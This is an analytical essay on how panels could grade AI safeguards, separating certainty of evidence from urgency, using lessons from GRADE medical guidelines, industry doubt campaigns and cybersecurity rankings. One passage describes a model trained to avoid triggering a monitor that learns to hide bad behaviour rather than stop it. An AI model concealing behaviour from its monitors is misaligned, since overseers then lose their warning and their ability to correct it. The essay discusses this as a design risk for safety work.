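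The people who developed GRADE also make discordant recommendations. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared 45 guidelines from the GRADE Working Group or its two co-chairs with 88 guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine. The table compares these studies.

| Guidelines | Discordant recommendations | Share of all strong recommendations | Share of all recommendations with low or very low certainty | Fit one of the five situations |
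|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2007–2012 | 160 | 55% | 53% | 25 of 160 (16%) |
| UpToDate, 2015 | 366 | 12% | 8% | 204 of 349 (58%) |
| Heart organisations, 2013–2021 | 232 | 32% | 46% | 26 of 232 (11%) |
| ASCO, 2012–2021 | 122 | 23% | 30% | 40 of 122 (33%) |
| GRADE's developers, 2018–2022 | 104 | 57% | 15% | 91 of 104 (88%) |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, 2018–2022 | 504 | 54% | 33% | 19 of 504 (4%) |

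When the certainty of evidence was low or very low, GRADE's developers made a strong recommendation only 15% of the time, compared with 53% at the WHO, and nearly all of theirs fitted an exception. The share of their strong recommendations that rested on weak evidence was still similar to the WHO's, because they had very little good evidence to work with. An audit of an AI framework should therefore measure how often weak evidence leads to a strong recommendation and how many of those recommendations fit an exception. The share of strong recommendations that rest on weak evidence is less useful, because the field has so little good evidence that almost any strong recommendation will count.

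The counts in the last column aren't perfectly comparable, because different reviewers decided what fitted. Yao and colleagues also compare their results with earlier ones in a way that favours the WHO. They report that 24% of the WHO's recommendations on poor evidence were inappropriate, compared with 31% of the heart organisations' evidence-based ones. The WHO figure leaves out misrated evidence and good practice statements, but the heart figure doesn't. Counting every discordant recommendation that fits none of the five situations raises the WHO figure to 45% (135 of 302).

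Strong recommendations based on weak evidence can be common in guidelines that cover emergencies. Eight Irish national clinical guidelines from 2019 to 2022 contained 151 strong recommendations, of which 78 were based on low or very low certainty evidence and another 18 on no studies. Several of these guidelines covered emergencies such as sudden bleeding during surgery, and 55 of the 78 recommendations fitted one of the five situations, usually the life-threatening one. None of the guidelines mentioned the situations, so readers had to work out for themselves whether an exception applied.

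*Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent count, covering 7,582 recommendations from 23 US medical societies. Of the 2,303 strong ones, 20% rested on weak or very weak evidence and another 20% on no evidence or unrated evidence. Strength matched the evidence best in societies that used GRADE and worst in the three that used a modified version of it. The modifications aren't necessarily the cause, because those three included the obstetricians' and neurologists' societies, whose fields may have weaker evidence.

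### Why WHO panels do it

*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015) reports interviews with WHO panel members who had made strong recommendations based on weak evidence. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were worth making, or worried that readers would ignore them. Others were highly certain that a measure worked even though they had rated the evidence as low certainty. Political considerations also influenced the recommendations.

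This private certainty was sometimes justified, which fits the finding that 33 of the 160 discordant recommendations had better evidence than the panels thought. In such cases, the panel should correct the rating and explain why. If it makes a strong recommendation without correcting the rating, readers can't tell whether the panel knows something the rating doesn't reflect or is overconfident.

An AI panel would have good reason to worry that the six companies in the White House accord will ignore its conditional recommendations, since they could easily treat these as optional when they set their minimum standards. But if the panel responds by strongly recommending every safeguard, the companies will again have a long list and no way to tell which items matter most.

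### Misuse of the label, or too strict a rule

Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic argue in *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?* that panels misuse the "strong" label and that this harms patients. Besides hormone replacement therapy, they cite women with breast cancer who had highly toxic stem cell transplants without benefit. A strong recommendation encourages a busy doctor to go ahead without asking what the patient wants. It can also discourage the trials that would show whether the advice was right.

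The direction of the recommendations supports their view. Of the heart organisations' 115 discordant consensus recommendations, 113 were in favour of doing something. GRADE's exceptions mostly lead panels to advise against a treatment or to choose the safer of two, so panels applying them carefully would have produced a more even mix of recommendations for and against.

Alternatively, the rule may be too strict, especially for public health. GRADE's weaker category works well when a doctor and a patient can talk the decision over, but a health ministry has to decide for everyone at once and may have to act before good evidence exists. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some panels may have deliberately taken the view that strong recommendations can be appropriate even when benefits and harms are uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues add practical reasons evidence may stay weak: trials can be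 unethical or infeasible, researchers often have to rely on surrogate outcomes, and advice may be needed while a field is still changing quickly. All of these reasons apply to AI safeguards against catastrophe.

This defence explains only some of the WHO's record, because 98 of its 160 discordant recommendations concerned drugs, which researchers can often test in trials. The defence is stronger as a criticism of the reviewers' method. Several of the reviewers helped to develop GRADE, and they checked only whether panels had followed its rule. A recommendation can break that rule and still be good advice, and the reviewers did not check whether patients did worse when panels broke it.

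The guidelines from GRADE's developers suggest that the exceptions cover most cases in which a strong recommendation makes sense. An AI panel could adopt these exceptions and add a requirement that, for every strong recommendation based on weak evidence, it state which exception applies and why it would regret little if the recommendation proved wrong. That would take a sentence or two per recommendation, and the Irish panels could have done it for most of theirs.

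### How often strong recommendations are reversed

If strong recommendations based on weak evidence are often mistaken, later panels should withdraw them more often. To test this, Mark Neuman and colleagues took 619 of the strongest recommendations from 11 heart guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 and looked for each one in the next version. Later panels kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014).

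Medical News Today reports that panels kept 90.5% of the recommendations supported by several randomised studies, 81.0% of those supported by one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. The rest were downgraded, reversed or dropped. Outright reversals were rare, at 0.3% of all recommendations, or about two.

Strong recommendations based on weak evidence are therefore less durable, although most of them survive. Survival doesn't prove that the advice was right, because a later panel may keep an opinion that nobody has tested, and a strong recommendation makes a test less likely. A recommendation may also be omitted because the treatment has gone out of use, not because the advice was wrong. The heart panels also used their own grading system, and these figures don't show which recommendations would have fitted one of GRADE's five situations.

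Strong recommendations for AI safeguards might not last long, since the evidence goes out of date quickly. A panel could state in advance which result would lead it to change the recommendation. For output screening, that result could be that novices do equally well on a harmless stand-in task with and without the filter. Researchers could run this test even after every company had adopted screening, because they would need only an unfiltered copy of the model in a laboratory.

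## Rating urgency separately from evidence

Panels that strongly recommend an AI safeguard on weak evidence usually do so because waiting seems dangerous. GRADE's form includes a question about whether the problem is a priority, but the published grade covers only certainty and strength, so readers can't tell from it how much harm a delay might cause. A separate urgency rating would show them, and it might also help with a long-running argument in AI policy about how much evidence governments should want before they act.

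### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of acting before there is strong evidence. According to its first edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make prevention impossible if AI capabilities advance suddenly. The 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) describes a more serious risk of acting too early, which is that policymakers might adopt harmful measures or entrench ones that don't work.

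The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, emphasises in its preliminary report that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to use it. When the United Nations (2026) announced the report in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising". The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", since researchers can get evidence sooner by building harder tests and tracking how AI systems behave after release. It also found dozens of governance instruments in use around the world, few of which measure whether they work.

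A certainty rating can't show how urgent a safeguard is, because urgency depends on how likely the danger is, and a study of the safeguard doesn't measure that likelihood.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that industries have long used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Their main examples are tobacco and fossil fuels, and Bommasani and colleagues describe both cases in detail.

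By 1954, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

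The oil industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, commissioned a report in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. An engineer warned the trade association's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the association published a booklet that played down the risk.

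In both cases, good evidence existed and companies hid or disputed it. A GRADE panel could probably have recommended strongly against smoking in the 1950s. The studies were observational, but smokers' risk of lung cancer was many times that of non-smokers, and GRADE reviewers can raise their certainty for an effect that large, though not for one as small as the 52% increase in overall deaths. Tobacco is therefore a good argument against letting companies decide how much evidence is enough, but a weaker one against asking for evidence at all. For AI catastrophes, much of the evidence does not exist. Bommasani and colleagues also caution that AI companies' motives may differ from those of tobacco and oil companies, since many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

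*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the comparison with tobacco companies. An industry can capture its regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that only the industry can produce. The researchers examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the idea that AI companies are overwhelming regulators through public comments. But tobacco companies did their damage by spreading doubt and concealing research, which a count of citations would not detect.

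### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it's a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules will produce the missing knowledge.

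Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments would create institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most capable models, assess the models' risks and have an outsider do the same, monitor how people use the models, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU had met nine of the goals in full and five in part. The UK and the US had each met only one, by having a government AI institute.

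Much of the list is paperwork, which matters more than it might seem. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's worried email in court. Companies that follow this advice produce less evidence about their own products, and a duty to document risks means they can no longer follow it.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the goals would burden developers by noting that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. Others may fear that the documents will lead to stricter rules later, but the paper replies that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. The second reply is convincing. The first is more convincing for registering a model than for assessing it independently, which takes expert time and access that a new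 competitor might struggle to provide.

Casper and colleagues want much the same rules as the people they criticise. They take issue with a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which said that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. But the California report that Bommasani helped to lead a year later favours disclosure requirements, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which Casper and colleagues also recommend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by AI researchers from many countries, similarly calls on policymakers to set up evidence-generating reporting by frontier developers. The remaining disagreement is over committal measures, such as blocking a release, when the evidence is thin.

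In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls for scientific consensus as well as rigorous evidence. He argues that AI has no established process for reaching consensus and that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should create one. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors try to agree through discussion. If they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of likelihood.

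The IPCC publishes a full assessment about every five years, which is very slow for AI. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a government that waits one year for a consensus will face systems that can complete tasks three to eight times as long. Bommasani acknowledges that consensus often emerges slowly and wants scientists to pursue it more aggressively. The IPCC's standard terms may be more useful here than its timetable, because scientists can use them to report disagreement about how likely a danger is without first resolving it.

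### Which risks can wait

Google DeepMind sorts risks partly by whether it can safely wait for evidence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy for most risks, in which a developer takes some precautions from the start, releases a product in stages, watches for problems and then adds safeguards aimed at the ones that occur. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and point out that airline deregulation brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. That example has little bearing on AI safeguards, because US deregulation removed controls on fares and routes and left the safety rules in place.

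Precautions against harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity have to come before the first case is observed. Shah and colleagues therefore want precautions against misuse and misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent). But they defer some more speculative risks until there is better evidence about the capabilities involved. These include AI systems whose goals drift as they learn on the job, systems that edit their own weights, and new dangers from superintelligence. Safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise, and some of the worries may turn out to be unfounded.

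Deferring work on these risks is safe only if someone will notice them in time. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities won't make large jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually. But they don't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, and they find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, which could leave very little warning. They propose using AI to speed up safety research too, though they admit that nobody can predict whether capabilities research will benefit more in the long run.

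A panel that defers action on a risk needs to know what would make it reconsider. Shah and colleagues partly provide this for goal drift by recommending that researchers keep measuring how well models learn new skills while they are running. A panel could name the test result that would reopen the decision for each safeguard it defers.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how certainty and urgency combine. Suppose an accident with an AI system would cost society 1,000 units and has a 2% chance of happening each year. A safeguard costs 1 unit a year and has a 30% chance of halving the risk. Otherwise it does nothing.

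Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 2% of 1,000, or 20 a year. The safeguard has a 30% chance of halving that loss, so it would save an expected 3 a year, or 2 after subtracting its cost. A panel should therefore recommend it, even though it will probably do nothing and reviewers would have very low certainty that it helps.

If the accident has only a 0.2% chance of happening each year, the expected saving falls to 0.3, which is less than the safeguard costs. The panel should then hold off, even though the evidence on the safeguard is the same.

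The panel could also commission a study that shows for certain whether the safeguard works. At a 2% risk, there is a 30% chance that the study finds the safeguard works, which nets 9 a year, and a 70% chance that it finds the safeguard useless, in which case the panel drops it. The average is 2.7 a year, an improvement of 0.7 because the panel avoids paying for a useless safeguard.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected saving from the unproven safeguard | Net value of adopting it now, per year | Average net value after a decisive study, per year | Best choice |
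|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | Adopt now |
| 0.5% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | Study first |
| 0.2% | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | Don't adopt yet |

At a risk of 0.2%, even a safeguard that certainly works would save only 1 a year, which is exactly what it costs. Studying it first is therefore worth paying for only if the danger might grow or the safeguard might get cheaper, and with AI both are quite likely.

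At a 2% risk, the panel must also decide when to do the study. The next table shows each policy's total net value over time, excluding the cost of the study.

| Policy | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never study | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Study for a year, then decide | 0 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Adopt now, study for a year, then decide | 2 | 7.4 | 12.8 |

Compared with adopting the safeguard without a study, waiting for a study loses 2 in the first year and gains 0.7 in each later year, so its total becomes higher in the fourth year. Adopting the safeguard while studying it is better than either option, but only if people can drop the safeguard when it fails and if adopting it doesn't prevent the study.

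The World Health Organization did something similar during the covid-19 pandemic. It first issued interim advice on preventing infection, based on the evidence available and its existing guidelines for other respiratory diseases, and applied GRADE later. *Preparing to Respond to the Next Pandemic*, a review of that work, describes the GRADE process as rigorous but so slow that it delayed guidelines and training materials. It suggests preparing standard templates in advance for "unknown pathogens". An AI panel could likewise draft interim advice for a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected.

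The panel doesn't have to agree with the calculation's assumption that the safeguard has a 30% chance of working. At a 2% risk, adoption is worthwhile if that chance is above 10%. At a 0.2% risk, adoption can at best break even. So one group that knows about the safeguard could rate certainty and another that knows about the danger could rate urgency, but the panel needs both ratings to decide.

To keep the ratings separate, the second group should rate urgency as though the safeguard works. A year's delay then means a loss of 10 at a 2% risk and 1 at a 0.2% risk, before counting the cost of the safeguard. If the group allowed for the 70% chance that the safeguard fails, doubts about it would lower both the evidence and urgency ratings, and readers would count those doubts twice.

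### How sure anyone is about the danger

The 2% in the example needs a basis. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts interpret the partial evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control very differently. Some think these dangers are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could arise within months.

Suppose a panel can't tell whether the yearly chance of the accident is 2% or 0.2%. If it considers the two equally likely, the average is 1.1%, and the unproven safeguard saves 1.65 a year and is worth adopting. It remains worth adopting as long as the higher figure has at least a 26% chance of being right. A small group of worried experts can therefore justify a cheap safeguard without convincing the others, but only if the panel has some reason to take their estimate seriously.

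An urgency rating therefore needs a certainty rating of its own. A panel might publish "high urgency, low certainty about the danger, very low certainty about the safeguard". Funders could use these separate ratings to decide what to study. If the panel disagrees mostly about the danger, testing the model's capabilities may be more useful than another trial of the safeguard.

Such ratings would vary widely between risks. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For possible dangers from future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Theory can sometimes provide high certainty. As Bommasani and colleagues note, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. Scientists on the Manhattan Project also used theory to rule out the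 possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But they had well-tested physical laws, and nobody has comparable laws for predicting how an AI system or a terrorist will behave.

Urgency can also change quickly. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people make weapons. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Acting before the danger is established, as Anthropic did, broadly fits the calculation when a safeguard's burden is small compared with the possible harm.

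Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. This is a serious objection to claiming that the chance is 2% rather than 1%. But the decision in the example requires only a judgment about whether the chance is above 0.67%, the point at which the unproven safeguard becomes worth adopting. A panel that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to adopt the safeguard, and in deciding it treats the chance as either above or below 0.67%.

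Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other technology. He is right to measure marginal risk, so the 2% should exclude attacks that could do the same damage using only a search engine. But governments that did nothing until they understood the marginal risk would in effect be treating an unknown danger as zero.

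### Safeguards that do harm or can't be dropped

The example assumes that a failed safeguard only wastes money. Suppose instead that it has a 30% chance of halving the risk, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of doubling the risk. The chance of doubling the risk adds an average of 2 a year in harm, which reduces the expected saving from 3 to 1, so the safeguard only breaks even. The panel should then study it first, because a decisive study would still make the safeguard worth 2.7 a year.

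AI safeguards can backfire. For example, a developer might monitor a model for bad behaviour and then train the model to avoid setting off the monitor. Shah and colleagues warn that the model could learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The developer would then be worse off than before, because the monitor would no longer give any warning.

Adopting a safeguard immediately also loses much of its advantage if people can't drop the safeguard later. The panel then can't use what it learns from the study, so immediate adoption earns 2 a year forever, and in the fourth year it falls behind the policy of studying first. Laws are hard to repeal, and companies and auditors build jobs around whatever the law requires. A panel could reduce this problem by giving each urgent recommendation an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it.

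Delay can also have permanent effects. The internet's engineers designed its early protocols for a small, trusted community. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had pointed out the weaknesses long before, but by the time the internet became commercial, the insecure design was largely locked in. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a reason to build safety in early. The example supports starting early on safeguards that would be hard to add later, such as secure storage for a model's weights. A filter is much easier to add later, so a panel can wait longer for evidence about it.

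If every company adopts a safeguard at once, researchers can't study its effects because they have no comparison group. A government that wants to require incident reporting could instead randomly choose half of the companies to start a year before the others. Researchers could compare the two groups during that year, and every company would be covered by the end of it. If the danger is extremely urgent, a year might be too long to leave half of the companies out.

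### Urgency as a licence for anything

If the accident in the example costs 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a safeguard that costs 1 a year is worth adopting as long as it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of halving the risk. Hardly anyone could prove that a proposal's chance is lower than that. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in its campaign of denial, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". He thought governments should do whatever is reasonable in the circumstances. That is good advice about tobacco, but people could use it to justify banning all AI research as easily as setting up an incident database.

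Large stakes also magnify a safeguard's possible harms. If an accident costs 1,000,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safeguard doubles the risk adds an expected loss of 2 a year, which is more than the safeguard's price. When a panel has no evidence either way, the chance of harm may well cancel out the chance of benefit. The panel needs some reason to think the safeguard is more likely to help than to harm, such as a laboratory result or a plausible mechanism.

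Urgency ratings can help a company decide which danger to spend its budget on, but not which safeguards to choose against that danger. Suppose a company can afford 10 of the 100 safeguards available against a single danger. All 100 are equally urgent. The company should pick the 10 with the best chance of a large effect, and it needs ratings of effect size and certainty to identify them.

### A crowded top category

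Panels that rate urgency by how bad an outcome would be will put every safeguard against catastrophe in the top category. Deadline-based categories would probably spread the safeguards out more. A panel could separate the safeguards a developer must decide on before its next major release from those it can decide on within a year and those that can wait for a named test result. A safeguard against a severe but still distant danger would go in the last category. Shah and colleagues have deferred some of the risks from superintelligence in this way. The panel could also limit the first category to as many safeguards as a company can realistically put in place before a release, so that adding one means moving another down.

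Developers control their release dates, so a company could bring a launch forward and then claim that it had no time to put the safeguards in place. The panel could prevent this by tying the deadline for safeguards to the release, so that a developer that isn't ready has to postpone the launch.

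## How AI and cybersecurity safeguards are ranked today

A company that knows which danger to tackle first still has to choose among the safeguards against it. A few research groups have asked experts to compare AI safeguards, or the risks that safeguards should reduce. In computer security, government agencies have published ranked lists of safeguards for years, based partly on what they saw while responding to attacks.

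### Surveys of experts on AI safeguards

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were current. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each of 27 safeguards would effectively reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and discrimination. They also chose the ten safeguards they thought would work best in combination. The table shows the eight safeguards the paper recommends.

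| Safeguard | Experts who agreed that it would work (range across the four harms) |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
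| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits in their best ten. At least 91% considered each of the 27 safeguards technically feasible.

These percentages measure how many people endorse a claim, not how much harm a safeguard would prevent. Suppose 90% of experts think one safeguard would cut a risk by 2%, and 60% think another would cut it by half. If everyone else expects no effect, the average expected cut is 1.8% for the first and 30% for the second, but the first would rank higher in a survey like this one. Uuk and colleagues also caution that an expert who agrees a safeguard would work doesn't necessarily want companies to adopt it, since the survey didn't fully consider costs.

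Many of the gaps in the table are too small to justify ranking one safeguard above another. With 76 respondents, a figure of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That margin assumes a random sample, but three-quarters of the 303 people invited didn't complete the survey. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who finished, so the results include few views from people who would have to put the safeguards in place.

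*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a very different result for audits. It describes a Delphi study at RAND, a US research organisation, in which experts answered the same questions over several rounds and could change their answers after seeing what the others thought. In early 2025, 24 US experts assessed 11 categories of law and policy. They were most hopeful about incentives to find and disclose risks and about voluntary safety standards, and least hopeful about mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what. By the last round, they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

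The two groups may not disagree about audits. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that the law required each safeguard, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. The RAND experts had to consider whether a policy was desirable and feasible, and they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. An audit requirement could work very well if carried out properly and still have little chance of becoming law. The White House accord avoids the need for a law, but it doesn't guarantee that audits will be done well.

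### Forecasts with and without safeguards

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, led from MIT, with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks but no safeguards. For each risk in their field, they estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, first under business as usual and then assuming that companies and governments adopt "pragmatic mitigations".

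| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | About 45% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | About 40% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | About 60% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

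A panel could use these figures to rate urgency but not to choose a safeguard, because the scenario described the mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have skewed the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website that presents the results, describes its list as ranking risks by how much mitigations reduce their severity. This ranking may not show where safeguards work best. The reductions ranged only from 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and a risk that starts with a higher score has more room to drop. Saeri and colleagues say their study can't separate this effect from a real difference in how well mitigations work.

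*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a study in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and how specific safeguards would change it. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The specialists' forecasts fell back close to 0.3% with safeguards that included compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protections on the models themselves, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

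This forecast is closer to what a grading panel needs because it gives an effect size. A drop of 1.2 percentage points in the annual risk of 100,000 deaths means 1,200 fewer expected deaths a year. But it is still a forecast, and because it combines DNA screening with the model protections, it doesn't show which would reduce the risk more.

### Letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives letter grades to companies rather than safeguards in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies in each of six domains, using evidence organised under 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their scores. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

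One indicator concerns bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A company can earn credit for a good bounty scheme even if no one has shown that such schemes reduce harm. Readers also cannot derive a ranking of safeguards from the letter grades, because each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

A company's grade can also change when the institute changes its indicators. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after the winter 2025 edition, but the institute had since added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, so the lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's safeguards got worse.

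The reviewers questioned how much developers rely on two safeguards, studying a model's internal workings and reading its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention." That objection seems hasty, since detecting a harmful plan prevents harm if somebody stops it in time. A customer could reasonably consult the index when choosing between AI suppliers. For a safety lead at a company graded F, the index lists recommendations but doesn't estimate how much harm each one would prevent.

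### Why GRADE doesn't treat opinion as evidence

GRADE has no starting level for expert opinion, because an opinion is somebody's interpretation of the evidence, and GRADE reviewers want to rate the evidence directly. Many of the experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues compared AI incident reporting to successful systems in industries such as aviation. If 60 experts are all relying on the aviation record, they share one body of indirect evidence, and counting their agreement as 60 pieces of evidence would make the case for incident reporting look much stronger than it is.

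Experts may also know things that nobody has published, such as near misses at their own company. A panel can use these observations if the experts record how many cases they saw, over what period, and what happened. The certainty of this evidence would probably be very low, but others could check the cases and add their own.

GRADE panels do rely on judgment for some decisions, such as whether a measure is feasible or acceptable, and the RAND results could inform those decisions. The survey by Uuk and colleagues is harder to use in GRADE because it collected judgments about whether safeguards work, a question GRADE reviewers want studies to answer. The survey could still help funders decide what to study, starting with incident reporting, which drew the most agreement but has no outcome data.

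### Rankings in computer security

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents* rates 37 safeguards for computer networks. The directorate, a government agency, draws on its experience of responding to attacks and testing government networks. It rates eight safeguards "essential", nine "excellent", fifteen "very good", one "good" and four "limited". It rates cost and likely resistance from users separately.

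| Safeguard | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Ongoing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing updates for applications | Essential | Low | High | High |
| Multi-factor authentication | Essential | Medium | High | Medium |
| Operating system features that block common types of attack | Excellent | Low | Low | Low |
| Hunting for intruders already in the network | Very good | Low | Very high | Very high |
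| Antivirus software that recognises known malware | Limited | Low | Low | Low |
| Recording network traffic for later analysis | Limited | Low | High | Medium |

A small firm can see from the table that the operating system features are good value and that recording traffic can probably wait. If the directorate had combined the columns into one grade, intruder hunting, which is effective but expensive, might have scored about the same as basic antivirus software, which is cheap but weak. However, the table has no column for certainty, so a reader can't tell whether a rating is based on hundreds of incidents or on a best guess.

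Most of the scale does little to separate the safeguards, because 32 of the 37 are rated "very good" or above. The "essential" category is more useful because it contains only eight, which the directorate treats as a baseline for every organisation.

An earlier version also numbered the safeguards in order. The directorate dropped the numbers because some readers misinterpreted them, and replaced them with a suggested order for each threat. A single numbered list can't show that the best first step depends on the attacker. Against ransomware, the directorate suggests starting with backups. Against employees who steal data, it suggests first controlling USB sticks and other removable devices and then monitoring outgoing email, although it rates both only "very good".

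Ratings also need updating as attackers change their methods. The Australian Signals Directorate raised multi-factor authentication to "essential" because password theft had become so common. The directorate last updated its companion guidance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2010) in February 2017, and the guidance's table still includes advice on blocking Flash, a browser add-on that Adobe has since withdrawn.

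NIST used to rank safeguards too. Revision 4 of its security catalogue, SP 800-53, gave them priority codes, with P1 safeguards to be put in place first, then P2, then P3. The codes were meant only to set the order, so an organisation that needed a P3 safeguard still had to adopt it eventually. NIST dropped the codes in revision 5, published in 2020, but kept separate baselines for systems where a breach would do little, moderate or severe damage.

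The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, sorts its 153 safeguards into three implementation groups. The first contains 56 that every organisation should have. The second adds 74 for organisations with more to protect, and the third adds the last 23 for those facing sophisticated attackers. Under this scheme, a small business can reasonably stop at the first group, at least for now.

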